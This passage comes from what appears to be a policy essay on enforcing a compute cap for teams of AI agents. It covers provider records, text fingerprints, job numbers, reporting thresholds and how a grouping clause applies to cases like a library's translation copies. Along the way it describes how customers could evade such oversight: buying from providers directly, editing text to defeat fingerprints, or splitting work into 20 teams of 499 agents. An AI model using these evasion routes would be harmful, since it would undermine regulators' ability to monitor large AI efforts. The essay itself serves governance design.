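Using several providers is common and often innocent. *State of AI* (Aubakirova and Midha, 2025) describes OpenRouter, a service that passes developers' requests to more than 300 models from over 60 providers. An intermediary like that could see both halves of the team, but a customer trying to avoid the cap would buy from each provider directly.

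Suspicious signs would include two accounts with the same payer that start and stop together, or a shared code repository that both sets of agents keep editing. A large bill can also reveal a large project. The programmer Willison (2026), in *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem*, calculates that OpenAI's 300 billion output tokens would have cost $15 million at the public price of GPT-6 Astra. At that price, the 130 billion tokens used for Navier–Stokes in under four days would have cost $6.5 million, which an outside customer would struggle to hide from an auditor. A laboratory running its own model receives no such bill, so the inspector would need its internal usage records.

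Providers could help by computing a short code, called a fingerprint, from the text of each input and output and storing it. A match would show that text had moved from one provider's model to another's, without anyone having to read it. But changing a single word changes an ordinary fingerprint, so this would only catch customers who pass the text on unedited.

A better fix is to require the person who controls the team to attach a job number to every request, use the same number with every provider, and record which agents sent messages to which. At 100 bytes per message, the record for the whole Navier–Stokes effort would take only 270 megabytes. Confidentiality is a bigger problem than storage, because job numbers reveal which projects a company is working on and how much it spends on them. *Keep the Future Human* aims to limit oversight to telemetry, with no access to data or models,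 and records of senders and recipients would stay within that limit if they left out the text of the messages. Inspectors would need to see the text only when they suspected false job numbers.

The threshold for this duty determines how many people it burdens. With a cap of 10^17 FLOP/s, Aguirre's ratio of a hundredth sets the threshold at 10^15 FLOP/s. That is only 50 agents at 100 tokens per second on the assumed model, so a good many software companies would have to keep records. A threshold of a tenth of the cap, or 500 agents, would spare most of them. But someone could then run 20 teams of 499 agents under different job numbers and stay below the threshold, so a company's total use would have to trigger an occasional check.

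The clause can also group too many copies together. Suppose a national library runs 10,000 copies of a model to translate its books, one book per copy. The copies share a task but pass nothing to one another, and software that only files the translations neither selects nor combines them, so the clause does not cover the library. If the library adds a program that merges all the translations into one encyclopedia, the clause applies and the library is at twice the lower limit. The drafter could exclude combinations that happen after the copies have finished, but that would also exempt 10,000 proof attempts whenever the checking came last. Applying "selects" at any time and "combines" only while the copies are running would separate these two cases, but it would let a company divide a large design into independent parts and assemble them afterward.
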